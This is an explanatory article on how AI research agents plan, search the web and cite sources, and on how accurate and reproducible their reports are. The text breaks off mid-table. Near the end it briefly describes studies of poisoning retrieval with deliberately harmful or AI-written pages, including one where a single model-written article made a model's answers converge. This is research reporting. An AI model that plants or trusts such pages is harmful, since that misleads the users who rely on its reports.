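# Accuracy, objectivity and reproducibility of AI research agents that plan, search the web and write reports

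## What research agents do and what their reports are judged on

An AI research agent is a program that takes a question, divides it into smaller ones, searches the web repeatedly, and writes a structured report with citations. It works for a few minutes to an hour without step-by-step direction from a person. Vendors mostly sell these agents as "deep research". *DRACO* (2026), a set of test tasks from the search company Perplexity, defines that term in much the same way and applies it to complex queries.

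The reports look like the work of a careful analyst, and companies market them for due diligence, literature reviews and market analysis. It is harder to tell whether anyone should rely on them, partly because "reliable" covers several properties that a report can have or lack separately. For example, an agent can cite real pages but misstate their contents, or describe every page correctly but miss the most important study.

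### Why a language model needs web pages

A research agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, then repeats the process until the report is complete.

Training of this kind gives a model a great deal of knowledge, because accurately predicting the word after "the capital of Australia is" requires it. But the procedure has no step for looking up a fact or for stopping when the fact is missing. If a user asks for the first-year results of an obscure traffic scheme, the model is still likely to produce a percentage, because sentences of that kind usually contain one. Developers call these inventions hallucinations. Further training can make a model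 respond more often that it doesn't have an answer, though not every time. The model also learns nothing from its training text about events after the date the text ends.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the agent's software fetches pages, puts their text into the model's input and instructs the model to write from that text. Assaf Elovic, who created the open-source research agent GPT Researcher, explained the reasoning in a 2023 blog post, *How we built GPT Researcher*. He argued that language models work best when they summarise and rewrite text they are given, so a model confined to such text should invent much less. He qualified this with "in theory" and "potentially", and the caution was warranted, because a model can still misread a page, mix up two pages or fill a gap from its training. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, still advises users to tell the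 agent to mark missing figures as unavailable "rather than estimating", which suggests that retrieval has not solved the problem. The page itself may also be wrong, but retrieval does let a reader open it and compare it with the report.

### One run of GPT Researcher

Anyone can read GPT Researcher's code and prompts, so it is a better example to study than its commercial rivals. Its README, the introductory page of the code repository, gives the sample query "why is Nvidia stock going up?" GPT Researcher's developers say it handles such a query in five steps.

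1. The software creates an agent specific to the task. For the Nvidia query this would plausibly mean telling the model to act as a financial analyst.
2. A "planner" generates a set of research questions, or sub-questions, that together should "form an objective opinion" on the task. Elovic took the idea from Plan-and-Solve, a method in which a model writes out a plan before carrying it out.
3. For each sub-question, a crawler agent finds web pages and scrapes them, which means extracting their text.
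4. A model summarises each page for whatever bears on the task, and the software records which page each summary came from.
5. A "publisher" filters the summaries, joins them together and has a model write the final report.

The third step runs in parallel. Elovic calculated that processing twenty pages one after another, at a minute each, would take at least twenty minutes. His agent opened them all at once and finished an average task in about three minutes. In his 2023 prompt for the fifth step, he asked for a detailed report of at least 1,200 words, with "facts and numbers if available", in the APA citation style and with all source addresses at the end. He also told the model to write "only based on the given information and nothing else".

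In this design, the model that writes the report works from model-written summaries of web pages, not from the pages themselves. A figure on a web page therefore goes through two rewrites before a reader sees it, and either one can drop a qualification.

An average GPT Researcher run takes about three minutes and costs about ten cents, according to the project's documentation (*Introduction*). It uses two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and more than twenty web sources. A newer mode that follows subtopics down a branching tree takes about five minutes and costs about forty cents.

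### From AutoGPT to the products of late 2026

Elovic built GPT Researcher in response to AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that let a language model set its own tasks and carry them out. When Elovic tried AutoGPT for online research, it fell into endless loops, lost track of its progress and "almost never actually completed the task". The repository for Elovic's *gpt-researcher* (2023) dates from 12 May of that year. An early article in The Decoder, *GPT-Researcher is an AI agent for autonomous research*, describes it as running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

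The large companies followed about a year and a half later. Google launched its product on 11 December 2024, OpenAI on 2 February 2025 and Perplexity on 14 February (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*). Willison judged that the three products "all do effectively the same thing". Anthropic announced a Research feature for its Claude models that spring (Willison, post of 2 May 2025).

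The commercial agents plan differently from the original GPT Researcher, which writes its whole list of sub-questions before working through it. OpenAI trained its model on hard browsing tasks using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), this taught the model to plan a many-step search, backtrack, and react to what it found. Google's agent searches, reads, looks for gaps and searches again, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* also describes searches that build on each other. In all of these agents, an early search result can redirect every later search, which helps the agent follow a lead but also gives two runs on the same question more chances to diverge.

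The products changed quickly during 2026. In February OpenAI moved its agent from the o3 and o4-mini models to GPT-5.2 and let users restrict it to chosen websites, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. In April *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two new versions of Google's agent, four months after developers first got access to it. On 9 September OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In October TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared the deep research modes of all four services.

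According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, by early December users could edit the research plan before the search began, interrupt the search to change its focus or sources, and afterwards consult a list of sources and a history of the agent's activity. Google estimates that a typical task for its research agent takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, while the Max version takes up to 160 searches and costs $3 to $7. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes. GPT Researcher is still under development, and its makers now offer it as an add-on that Claude can call.

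A 2025 test of "OpenAI Deep Research" measured models that the product no longer runs on by default, so its scores are a weak guide to what a user gets today. The kinds of error that such a test finds probably stay relevant longer than the scores.

### What the makers claim

According to the GPT Researcher README, the agent produces "detailed, factual, and unbiased research reports with citations" and "addresses misinformation, speed, determinism, and reliability". The documentation repeats the first claim and most of the second. Neither includes measurements of accuracy, bias or agreement between runs. Elovic's post mentions "some minor hallucinations in very few samples", without a count.

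"Factual" is the most straightforward of these claims, and a checker can test it one statement at a time. "Unbiased" rests on the argument that using more sources reduces bias, but the makers qualify the claim in a disclaimer further down the page, where they say they aim to reduce bias as much as they can, not to eliminate it. They also describe the software there as experimental and advise against using it for academic papers.

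"Determinism" is the claim in the README most likely to mislead. Elovic meant that the agent would always complete a finite list of tasks, in a fixed time and without human help, instead of getting stuck in endless loops as AutoGPT did. In computing, though, a deterministic procedure gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so a reader could reasonably expect two runs on one question to produce the same report. Elovic reports that the share of tasks completed rose to 100%, which is a real improvement on a program that seldom finished, but two completed runs can still produce conflicting reports. He also blurs the distinction in his post by referring to "deterministic, factual, and unbiased results".

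Among commercial vendors, Anthropic promises "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings", but such citations give grounds for trust only once someone has checked them.

### The properties of a report

Testing any of these claims requires first deciding which property to measure. Most tests assess individual claims, meaning single checkable statements in a report.

| Property | What has to hold | What a checker has to do |
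|---|---|---|
| Working link | The address opens the page that the report names | Open it |
| Relevance | The page deals with the subject of the claim | Skim the page |
| Support | The page contains what the claim asserts | Read the passage against the claim |
| Truth | The claim fits the best available evidence | Look beyond the cited page |
| Completeness | The report leaves out nothing important | Research the subject independently |
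| Balance | On a disputed question, each serious position gets a fair hearing | Know the positions and compare their treatment |
| Agreement between runs | A new run gives the same answer, findings and sources | Run the agent again |

Two rates follow from the table. Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that are supported by the pages they cite. Factual accuracy is the share of all claims, cited or not, that are true on the best available evidence.

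A report can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a city starts charging drivers to enter its centre. The city reports on its website that roadside nitrogen dioxide, a gas in exhaust fumes, fell by 12% in the first year. A research agent writes that the charge "cut air pollution by 12%" and links to the page.

The link works and the page is relevant, but it doesn't fully support the claim. The page covers only one pollutant, nitrogen dioxide, and only at the roadside. It also reports a fall during the first year, while "cut" implies that the charge caused the fall. A hasty checker who only looks for "12%" in both texts will pass the claim.

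The city's page can't show whether the claim is true. Air pollution also includes fine particles, some of which come from brakes and tyres or drift in from outside the city. If those barely fell, the claim is probably false. If a separate study had found that the charge reduced a broad index of pollution by 12%, the claim would be true, but its citation still wouldn't support it. If instead the agent had copied the page faithfully, and the city later found a faulty sensor and revised the figure to 7%, the claim would be fully supported but false. When OpenAI's agent was new, SlashGear's *What Is OpenAI Deep Research And What Can You Use It For?* warned that the agent could have trouble telling rumours from authoritative information. Faithfully summarising a false rumour would produce the same kind of error.

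Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepResearchEval* that the usual citation checks show whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and miss every claim that has no citation. They had a model search the web for evidence on the statements in 900 reports from nine commercial systems. The agent Manus did best, with 82.3% of its statements judged correct. The other 17.7% includes statements that the model could not settle, so the error rate is lower than that. Yet Manus came second to last when another model scored the same systems for qualities such as coverage, insight and clarity. Both sets of scores come from models and may be somewhat inaccurate, but the large difference between Manus's two rankings suggests that how polished a report is tells readers little about its accuracy.

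Suppose the agent correctly reports that roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 12% in the first year, but it also fell by 9% in similar cities that had no charge, because old diesel cars were leaving the roads everywhere. A report that omits the second figure contains no false sentence, but its readers will still credit the charge with far too much of the fall. Some tests don't distinguish such omissions from errors. *DRACO* measures "factual accuracy" mostly with a list of facts that a response must state correctly, so a report scores zero for a fact whether it leaves it out or gets it wrong.

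Balance becomes relevant when a report considers whether the charge was worth having. A report could quote the transport department and a health charity, both accurately, and give no space to shopkeepers or to night workers who have to drive. It would then be one-sided even though each claim was accurate, and its tone may still be neutral. This is a problem for *DRACO*, whose full title describes it as a test of objectivity, because the benchmark counts objectivity under presentation, as "objective tone". It also includes only tasks on which several experts would converge on what a good answer looks like. That rule makes sense for consistent grading, but it probably excludes many of the disputes in which one-sidedness does the most harm.

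Finally, suppose the user runs the agent five times. If the city's page comes first in the search results and the summary loses the same qualifications each time, all five reports will wrongly say that the charge cut air pollution by 12%. Runs can also report different findings that are both correct, such as the fall in nitrogen dioxide and an 18% fall in traffic. Agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if the runs made their mistakes independently, but runs that share a model, a search engine and a top-ranked page are likely to make the same mistakes.

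## Dividing the question into a plan

Two runs can make the same mistake because they read the same page, or because neither looked for the page that would have corrected it. The second kind of mistake can begin with the plan. If no sub-question about the driving charge covers fine particles, the report will probably leave them out, however carefully the agent reads what it finds.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, defines planning as turning the user's question and the model's prior knowledge into a structured series of subgoals. According to the survey, explicit plans direct the search better and reduce failures from trial and error. This is plausible, but the experiment that inspired GPT Researcher's planner can't establish it because it didn't involve research tasks.

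### Plan-and-Solve prompting

By 2023 researchers knew that a language model solves more word problems if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". The model then writes out its working before it answers. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this prompt on 100 school arithmetic problems. The model still got 46 wrong, and in 12 of those it had skipped a step.

To fix this, they replaced the one sentence with two: "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." The prompt contains no worked examples. It gives the problem as a question, followed by these two sentences as the start of the answer, which the model continues.

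A longer version, PS+, keeps the plan and adds instructions to prevent particular errors. Before planning, the model should "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals". While carrying out the plan, it should calculate intermediate values, paying attention to correct arithmetic and common sense, and then show the answer.

A separate call to the model then extracts the answer. The software sends back the problem, the trigger sentences and all of the model's working, followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". In one example, the model adds Grace's weight of 125 pounds to Alex's 498, and the second call returns only "623". A single number is easy to mark, but the second call doesn't check the working.

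Wang and colleagues ran their tests on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. They used ten datasets: six of arithmetic, two of common-sense questions and two of symbol puzzles. The table gives the average accuracy on the arithmetic datasets and the errors in the sample of 100 problems from the GSM8K dataset.

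| Prompt | Average arithmetic accuracy | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.4% | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-Solve (PS) | 72.9% | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| PS+ | 76.7% | 5 | 7 | 27 |

PS+ came within a percentage point of the 77.6% average for a prompt with eight worked examples, and it doesn't require anyone to write examples. Outside arithmetic, the gains were uneven. PS+ raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.2% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, but only from 63.8% to 65.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that leave the model to infer the intermediate steps. Of the ten datasets, StrategyQA is probably the closest to a research planner's task.

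The instruction to plan seems to have mattered. When Wang and colleagues told the model to extract the variables and solve the problem step by step, but not to plan, accuracy on GSM8K was 50.5%, lower than the 56.4% for "think step by step" alone. The PS+ scores are slightly inflated, though, because the team tried several wordings on each dataset and used a high-scoring one in the main results. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, three versions of the PS+ prompt scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results use the 46.0%.

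For research agents, the error counts are more informative than the averages. Under PS+, missing steps fell from 12 to 7, while misunderstandings stayed at 27. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't solve the problem of misunderstandings. A plan can keep a model from forgetting a step, but a model that has misread the problem will usually carry the misreading into its plan.

The same thing can happen to a research agent. Suppose a user asks whether the driving charge "worked" and wants to know whether the shops in the centre survived it. An agent that takes this for a question about air pollution can write a thorough plan and an accurate report that don't answer the user's question. OpenAI's option to edit the plan before the search begins is a better safeguard against this than any planning prompt, because only the user knows what the question meant.

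None of the ten datasets required searching, using sources or writing a report. A model can plan the whole solution to an arithmetic problem before it starts because the problem contains the figures it needs, but a research question rarely contains the facts that determine what to ask next. GPT Researcher also splits planning and solving between separate agents, whereas in Plan-and-Solve one model does both in a single stretch of text. The Plan-and-Solve paper is a reasonable inspiration for GPT Researcher's design, but its results are not evidence that the design makes reports more accurate.

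With current models, the planning prompts may no longer help even with arithmetic. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) tested a version of PS+ on Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. There was no noticeable difference from simply asking for step-by-step reasoning. The largest model tested solved 99.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with either prompt. On GSM-Hard, which puts unusual numbers into school maths problems, it scored 71.0% with the planning prompt and 70.1% with the step-by-step prompt. The length of its working barely changed either.

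The scoring counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which could hide a small benefit. The Qwen3 models are also well behind those in today's commercial agents. Still, the likely explanation is that reasoning models already plan without being prompted, and this should apply at least as much to newer ones. A planning prompt is probably more useful now for telling the model things it can't work out, such as what the user wants the report for and which sources are acceptable.

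### Three designs on one question

Suppose a user asks "Has the driving charge made the city's air cleaner?" without knowing that the city also replaced its diesel buses with electric ones in the month the charge began. A good report has to discuss the buses, because they might account for much of the improvement.

GPT Researcher's planner writes its whole list of sub-questions before the first search. The list might cover how nitrogen dioxide has changed, how traffic has changed, what health researchers have found and what critics say. Crawlers then work on all four at once. One of the pages about nitrogen dioxide mentions the new buses in passing, but the program cannot add a fifth sub-question about them. The summary of that page may drop the remark, and at best the model that writes the report gets one sentence about the buses and no figures.

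This design is fast because no sub-question has to wait for another. It also works through its whole list, and a reader can see at once from the list that the buses are missing. But it can't recover from a bad list within the run. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that keeps revising its outline, and observes that the initial outline could still substantially influence the later steps and the quality of the report. An agent that never revises its list presumably depends on it even more.

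*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a step-by-step loop that needs no complete plan at the start. The model writes a "thought", such as a sentence about what to look up next, and then an action, such as a search. The software adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input, and the model writes its next thought using all the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. A thought also counts as an action, but it only adds text to the input and has no effect on the outside world. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer.

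When asked about the driving charge, a ReAct agent might search for nitrogen dioxide figures, read about the buses and search for those next. It could then look for cities that bought electric buses but have no driving charge. A human researcher would do much the same. This is slow, because each search has to wait for the one before it. The agent can also miss parts of the question, because it has no list of topics to return to. After several productive searches about buses, it may write its report about them and never return to traffic.

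Yao and colleagues tested the loop on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with deliberately weak tools. The model could fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or answer. On FEVER, which tests judging claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for step-by-step reasoning alone.

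They then read 200 of the HotpotQA runs. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of the ReAct failures, including runs where the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures when the model didn't search, but ReAct got off track more often. The endless loops Elovic complained about in AutoGPT are a similar fault, and they help explain why he preferred a fixed list.

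Current models are far better at this than PaLM was, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but agents still depend on a growing record. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models used information less well as their input grew longer. It also gives an example of how an early error spreads. An agent is asked for the age of the US president's wife when the Camp David Accords were signed. If it wrongly settles on Ronald Reagan as the president, it can find his wife's date of birth, subtract correctly and still give the wrong age.

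**A plan that grows.** *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, September 2026) combines the two approaches. A model called the orchestrator plans a small batch of sub-questions, and a separate agent runs a ReAct loop for each one. In the driving charge example, the first batch might cover only nitrogen dioxide and traffic, with the two agents working in parallel.

Each agent returns a short record with its answer, an explanation, the main steps it took, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a list of uncertainties. Suppose the nitrogen dioxide record gives a fall of 12% and lists the new buses as an uncertainty. The orchestrator labels every record "Success", "Uncertain" or "Not Found". If it labels this one "Uncertain", it must schedule another attempt with a different search strategy, up to three attempts in total. In the same turn it can add new sub-questions, perhaps about the emissions of the old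 buses and the air in similar cities. Once the evidence seems sufficient, it schedules a final step that writes the answer.

DAGent takes its name from "directed acyclic graph", a diagram without loops, in which arrows run from each finding to the sub-questions that use it. The system only adds to this graph, so no plan for the whole task exists in advance. One weakness is that the agents working on sub-questions can't see the user's original question. They see only the orchestrator's instructions and the records of earlier findings it has linked to their task. If the orchestrator drops a condition when it writes a sub-question, the agent can't restore it from the user's question.

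| | Fixed plan (GPT Researcher) | Step-by-step loop (ReAct) | Growing plan (DAGent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses its sub-questions | All before the first search | One step at a time, after each result | In small batches, after labelling the last batch |
| Speed | High, because all sub-questions run in parallel | Low, because each search waits for the last | In between, with parallel work inside a batch |
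| Coverage | The whole list, but little outside it | New leads, possibly at the expense of other parts of the question | New leads and the other parts, if the orchestrator asks for them |
| Recovery from a bad first plan | None within the run | Possible at every step, though the agent can get stuck | Up to two more attempts at a weak sub-question, plus new sub-questions |

### How much revising the plan helps

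Comparisons between complete agents rarely show the effect of planning, because the agents also differ in their models and search tools. Liu and colleagues changed the planning method within their own system but kept the model, Qwen3-32B, and the search tools the same. They used three benchmarks with short answers that a model can grade. BrowseComp-Plus has questions about obscure facts, which the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of pages instead of the live web. GAIA has varied tasks for a general assistant, and xbench-DeepSearch has search questions in Chinese.

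| Way of planning | BrowseComp-Plus (150 questions) | GAIA (103) | xbench-DeepSearch (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan grown batch by batch | 47.3% | 55.3% | 65.0% |
| Full plan at the start, then patches | 42.0% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Full plan at the start, no changes | 33.3% | 42.7% | 55.0% |

Out of 353 questions, the growing plan got about 193 right, the patched plan 176 and the unchanged plan 149. Most of the gain over the unchanged plan came from being able to revise the plan, and a smaller part came from planning in batches. Each percentage comes from a single run, so the 17-question lead over the patched plan is somewhat uncertain, although the growing plan led on all three benchmarks. The 44-question lead over the unchanged plan is much less likely to be due to chance.

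Liu and colleagues also ran a plain ReAct agent, which works in a loop without a plan, using the same model and a long input limit. It scored 31.3%, 39.8% and 58.0%, or about 146 correct answers in all, almost the same as the unchanged plan. The large improvement came from combining a plan with a loop. DAGent also beat FlowSearch, the best competing system tested with this model, by 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, which the team did not test in FlowSearch, DAGent led the best competitor by 2.0 to 5.8 points.

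Committing to a full plan early was slower. On BrowseComp-Plus, the patched plan took an average of 732 seconds per question, while the growing plan took 542 and processed about 30% fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to branches of the full plan that turn out to be unnecessary but that the agent explores anyway. In the patched plan, 40% of the sub-questions never contributed to the answer, compared with 25% in the growing plan.

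DAGent's orchestrator labelled 61.9% of the sub-questions in the first batches "Success", 34.9% "Uncertain" and 3.2% "Not Found". Further attempts turned 44.4% of the "Uncertain" and "Not Found" sub-questions into successes. That is a useful recovery rate, but the labels are one model's assessment of another model's work. If an agent returns a wrong answer with high confidence and a plausible source, the orchestrator may label it "Success" and build on it.

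These benchmarks probably exaggerate the disadvantage of a fixed plan for report writing. One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the name of a person who took up a different tool for their work between the assassinations of John F. and Robert Kennedy. This person studied in Africa, Britain and the United States, and later built a venue that marked its 25th anniversary between 2015 and 2020. A planner can't write a precise sub-question about the person's career until a search finds a name. But for an overview of a driving charge, a competent planner can list most of the topics in advance and will miss only the surprises, such as the buses. Liu and colleagues say their evidence doesn't extend to open-ended reports.

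Turali and colleagues obtained a similar result with another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They compared two versions of their system that had the same research agents and the same verification agent. One kept its notes in prose, while the other kept a plan that it could revise and attached every finding to the sub-question that the finding answered. Accuracy was 41.3% with prose notes and 58.0% with the plan, a difference of 25 questions.

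The agent's research turned up names and other entities that weren't in the original question. With the plan, 77.4% of these appeared in a later search, compared with 32.1% without it, so the agent made more use of what it had learned. But the experiment changed both the planning and the record-keeping, and a tidy record of findings might produce much of the gain by itself.

In a separate test, Turali and colleagues kept the plan but removed the evidence checks that each finding had to pass before later steps could use it. The checks added 16.0 percentage points, about as much as the plan and the record together. They are the remedy for the Reagan error but, as the team concedes, they can't guarantee that the plan includes every necessary sub-question.

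### Whether planning makes reports more accurate

Few controlled tests have examined how planning affects whole reports. Most measure overall quality, coverage or citation accuracy, not factual accuracy. They also tend to compare one kind of plan with another, so they don't show how an agent would do without a plan.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026) reports the most detailed results, for a system that writes reports for companies. The system's plan records which sub-questions depend on others, so that the rest can run in parallel. When the researchers removed this information but kept the plan, the agent worked through the plan in sequence. On reports meant to help sales staff, the quality score (HAA) fell from 82.09 to 76.40, coverage fell from 4.31 to 4.10, and readability didn't change. The time per report rose from 47 minutes to 222.

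Rules for when to stop mattered even more to quality. Without explicit criteria for when a piece of research was complete, the agent used its tools about 30% less often and the quality score dropped to 73.67. It seems common for a good plan to fail because the agent abandons the right sub-question too early. A user can't detect this by reading the plan. The figures cover only one kind of report, though, and the differences might be smaller on others.

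*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sets an agenda for the whole report and then investigates each section separately. On samples from several report-writing benchmarks, it scored higher than both a version with simplified planning and a version in which one agent researched the entire report. The single agent had the complete plan, so poor planning can't explain its lower score. The more likely cause is the difficulty of keeping a whole report's research in one long record, which is also the weakness of ReAct.

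*A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025) presents an agent that divides a topic into a tree of subtopics, whose depth and breadth the user sets beforehand. The agent scored 34.72 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, while OpenAI's agent scored 46.45. The two agents also use different models, and OpenAI trained its model specifically for research. This could explain the entire gap, so the scores don't show that static plans are worse.

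*StackPlanner* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because every planning method in it used the same model to write the report. Its own planner produced the best reports overall with both writing models tested. With DeepSeek-V3.2, *WebWeaver* (2025), which rewrites its outline between searches, had the highest citation accuracy. With Qwen3-32B, StackPlanner had the highest, but at only 29.33%, so most of the citations in its reports failed the check.

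*A Tale of Two Graphs* reports a similar result. Its agent keeps a map of what it has learned, separate from the report's outline, and uses the map to decide what to explore next. The agent covered the evidence more broadly than a version without the map, but citation accuracy was nearly the same when several citations could jointly support a claim, at 90.51% with the map and 90.41% without it. This makes sense, because a plan affects which pages an agent looks for much more than whether it reports them correctly. Better planning is therefore a reasonable remedy for omissions like the electric buses, but there is little reason to expect it to stop an agent from reporting a 12% fall in roadside nitrogen dioxide as a 12% cut in air pollution.

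## Searching the web and choosing sources

To answer a sub-question in its plan, such as one about fine particles, the agent turns it into search queries, and a search engine ranks pages for each query. Software then extracts the text of some of those pages and passes on the parts that seem relevant. Evidence can be lost at each of these steps, and the report usually doesn't show that anything is missing.

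### From a sub-question to source text

The wording of a query favours some pages over others. A search for "driving charge cleaner air" will tend to find announcements of success, while "PM2.5 monitoring data", which uses the technical name for fine particles, is more likely to find measurements. According to GPT Researcher's *Configuration* guide, the agent takes five results per query by default. With one search engine, it needs at least five queries to retrieve more than 20 pages, and more if the results overlap.

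*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a search returns only titles, URLs and short extracts, and the model fetches the full text of a page separately. The model has to choose which pages to read based on this limited information, so it may skip a monitoring report with a dull title and read a press release instead.

Some of the best sources are hard to fetch. *VeriTrace* (2026) presents an agent that avoids pages behind paywalls and logins and obeys websites' rules restricting automated access. That is proper, but if the only careful study of fine particles were in a subscription journal, such an agent might have to rely on a newspaper's account of it. Agents can also miss content for technical reasons. GPT Researcher's default scraper, BeautifulSoup, reads a page's code without running it, so numbers that the code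 loads into a chart may be left out. The project also offers scraping that runs the code.

A filter then selects the passages that reach the writing model. GPT Researcher normally ranks scraped text by keywords, but users can switch to embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Both methods measure how well a passage matches the query, not whether it is true. If the city's website includes the sentence "station 4 gave faulty readings from March", the filter may discard it because it mentions neither the charge nor air pollution.

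Outdated pages are also a problem. After the city corrects its 12% figure to 7%, articles with the old figure stay online and may outrank the correction because other sites have had longer to link to them. GPT Researcher's *Search Engines* guide lists an optional time filter for one of its search services, but such a filter can't remove a new article that repeats the old figure.

### The argument from many sources

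GPT Researcher's developers rely on scraping many sites to deal with bad pages. They argue in the project's disclaimer that if the agent chooses "the most frequent information" from those sites, "the chances that they are all wrong is extremely low". An earlier version of the disclaimer specified over 20 sites. In his 2023 post on GPT Researcher, Elovic appealed to the law of large numbers. Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations settles close to a long-run value, but that value isn't guaranteed to be the truth.

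For a yes-or-no claim, such as whether fine particles fell, the argument needs four premises:

- Each site that addresses the claim is more likely to be right than wrong.
- The sites make their mistakes independently.
- The agent finds enough sites that address the same claim.
- The agent counts their answers and adopts the most common one.

Suppose all four premises hold and each of 20 sites is wrong 30% of the time. The report can be wrong if at least 11 sites are wrong, because they form a majority. The chance of exactly k wrong sites is C(20,k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k), where C(20,k) is the number of ways to pick k sites out of 20. Adding this up from k = 11 to k = 20 gives about 1.7%. This is much higher than the chance that all 20 are wrong (0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion), but far lower than the 30% for a single site. The argument therefore works well when its premises are true.

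The second premise is the weakest. The table shows what happens when some of the 20 pages copy their answer from a single source that is wrong 30% of the time, while the others remain independent.

| Pages that share one origin | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that all 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1 in 29 billion |
| 5 | 8.4% | 1 in 232 million |
| 10 | 29.2% | 1 in 565,000 |
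| 15 | 30.0% | 1 in 1,372 |

When 15 of the 20 pages share an origin, they determine the majority answer whatever the other five contain. If the origin is wrong, so is the majority, and reading 20 pages is no better than reading one. It is still very unlikely that all 20 are wrong, so the developers' sentence could be literally correct about an agent that gets almost a third of such claims wrong.

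If the errors in n pages are correlated, the pages are equivalent to about n/(1+(n−1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between the errors of any two pages, from 0 for independent pages to 1 for perfect copies. This statistical formula strictly applies to the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a vote. With r = 0.2, 20 pages are equivalent to about 4 independent ones and 200 pages to about 4.9, and no number of pages is equivalent to more than 1/r, which is 5.

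Relying on the majority of pages can also fail when most pages on a subject are wrong, perhaps because they predate a correction. If 60% are wrong, a majority of 20 independent pages will be wrong about 76% of the time, and adding pages makes this more likely. Claims with many possible answers, such as percentages, are somewhat safer because independent mistakes will seldom produce the same wrong number, although copied pages will repeat the same mistake.

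It is also doubtful that GPT Researcher counts how many sites report the same fact, since none of the settings in its configuration guide does this. If the agent does choose the most frequent information, that is probably only because some statements appear more often than others in the text given to the writing model. Reading more pages can still reduce bias, which is all the developers aim for, as long as the extra pages add new evidence.

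### Copied and AI-written pages

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many matching articles were missing. In a labelled subset, most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

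Only 165 of the 12,243 groups of copies spanned more than ten outlets, so fifteen copies among 20 pages would be an extreme case for news in general. It is more plausible for a search about one event, which can return many reprints of the same story.

Anyone can now use a language model to reword articles cheaply, and rewording makes copies much harder to detect. Metales and colleagues had the model phi4 reword 200 articles while keeping all the facts, and their text-matching software linked none of the new versions to the originals.

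In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for the marketing firm Graphite, applied an AI-text detector to the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures probably overstate the share for research questions, because most of the questions compared products, brands or places, which attract a lot of promotional writing. For more general advice questions, the June figure was 27.5%. The study left out questions with a single factual answer, and such detectors sometimes misclassify text.

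An AI-written page can be accurate, but its errors may match those of the agent's own model, which is a problem for the many-sources argument. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when that particular wrong answer is already plausible to the model. Druck and Smith found a related effect in a simulation with GPT-5.2 Chat. They turned one of the model's answers into an article and replaced one of the original sources with it. The share of comparison questions for which all ten of the model's answers named the same items rose from 3.0% to 22.8%, although the article added no new evidence.

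Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) warn in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that AI-written pages can also crowd out other results. When they added deliberately harmful pages to a collection, BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, returned about 19% of the harmful content. Rankers built on language models suppressed it better. This is a reason to be wary of GPT Researcher's keyword filter, although that filter works on pages a search engine has already selected.

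### Whether models notice copies

A good researcher who finds the same figure on five websites will ask where the sites got it. To test whether language models allow for a shared source, Metales and colleagues showed four of them news reports with false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of 80 claims that each model accepted as true. In the last column, the prompt also stated that the copies were reprints of one wire story.

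| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
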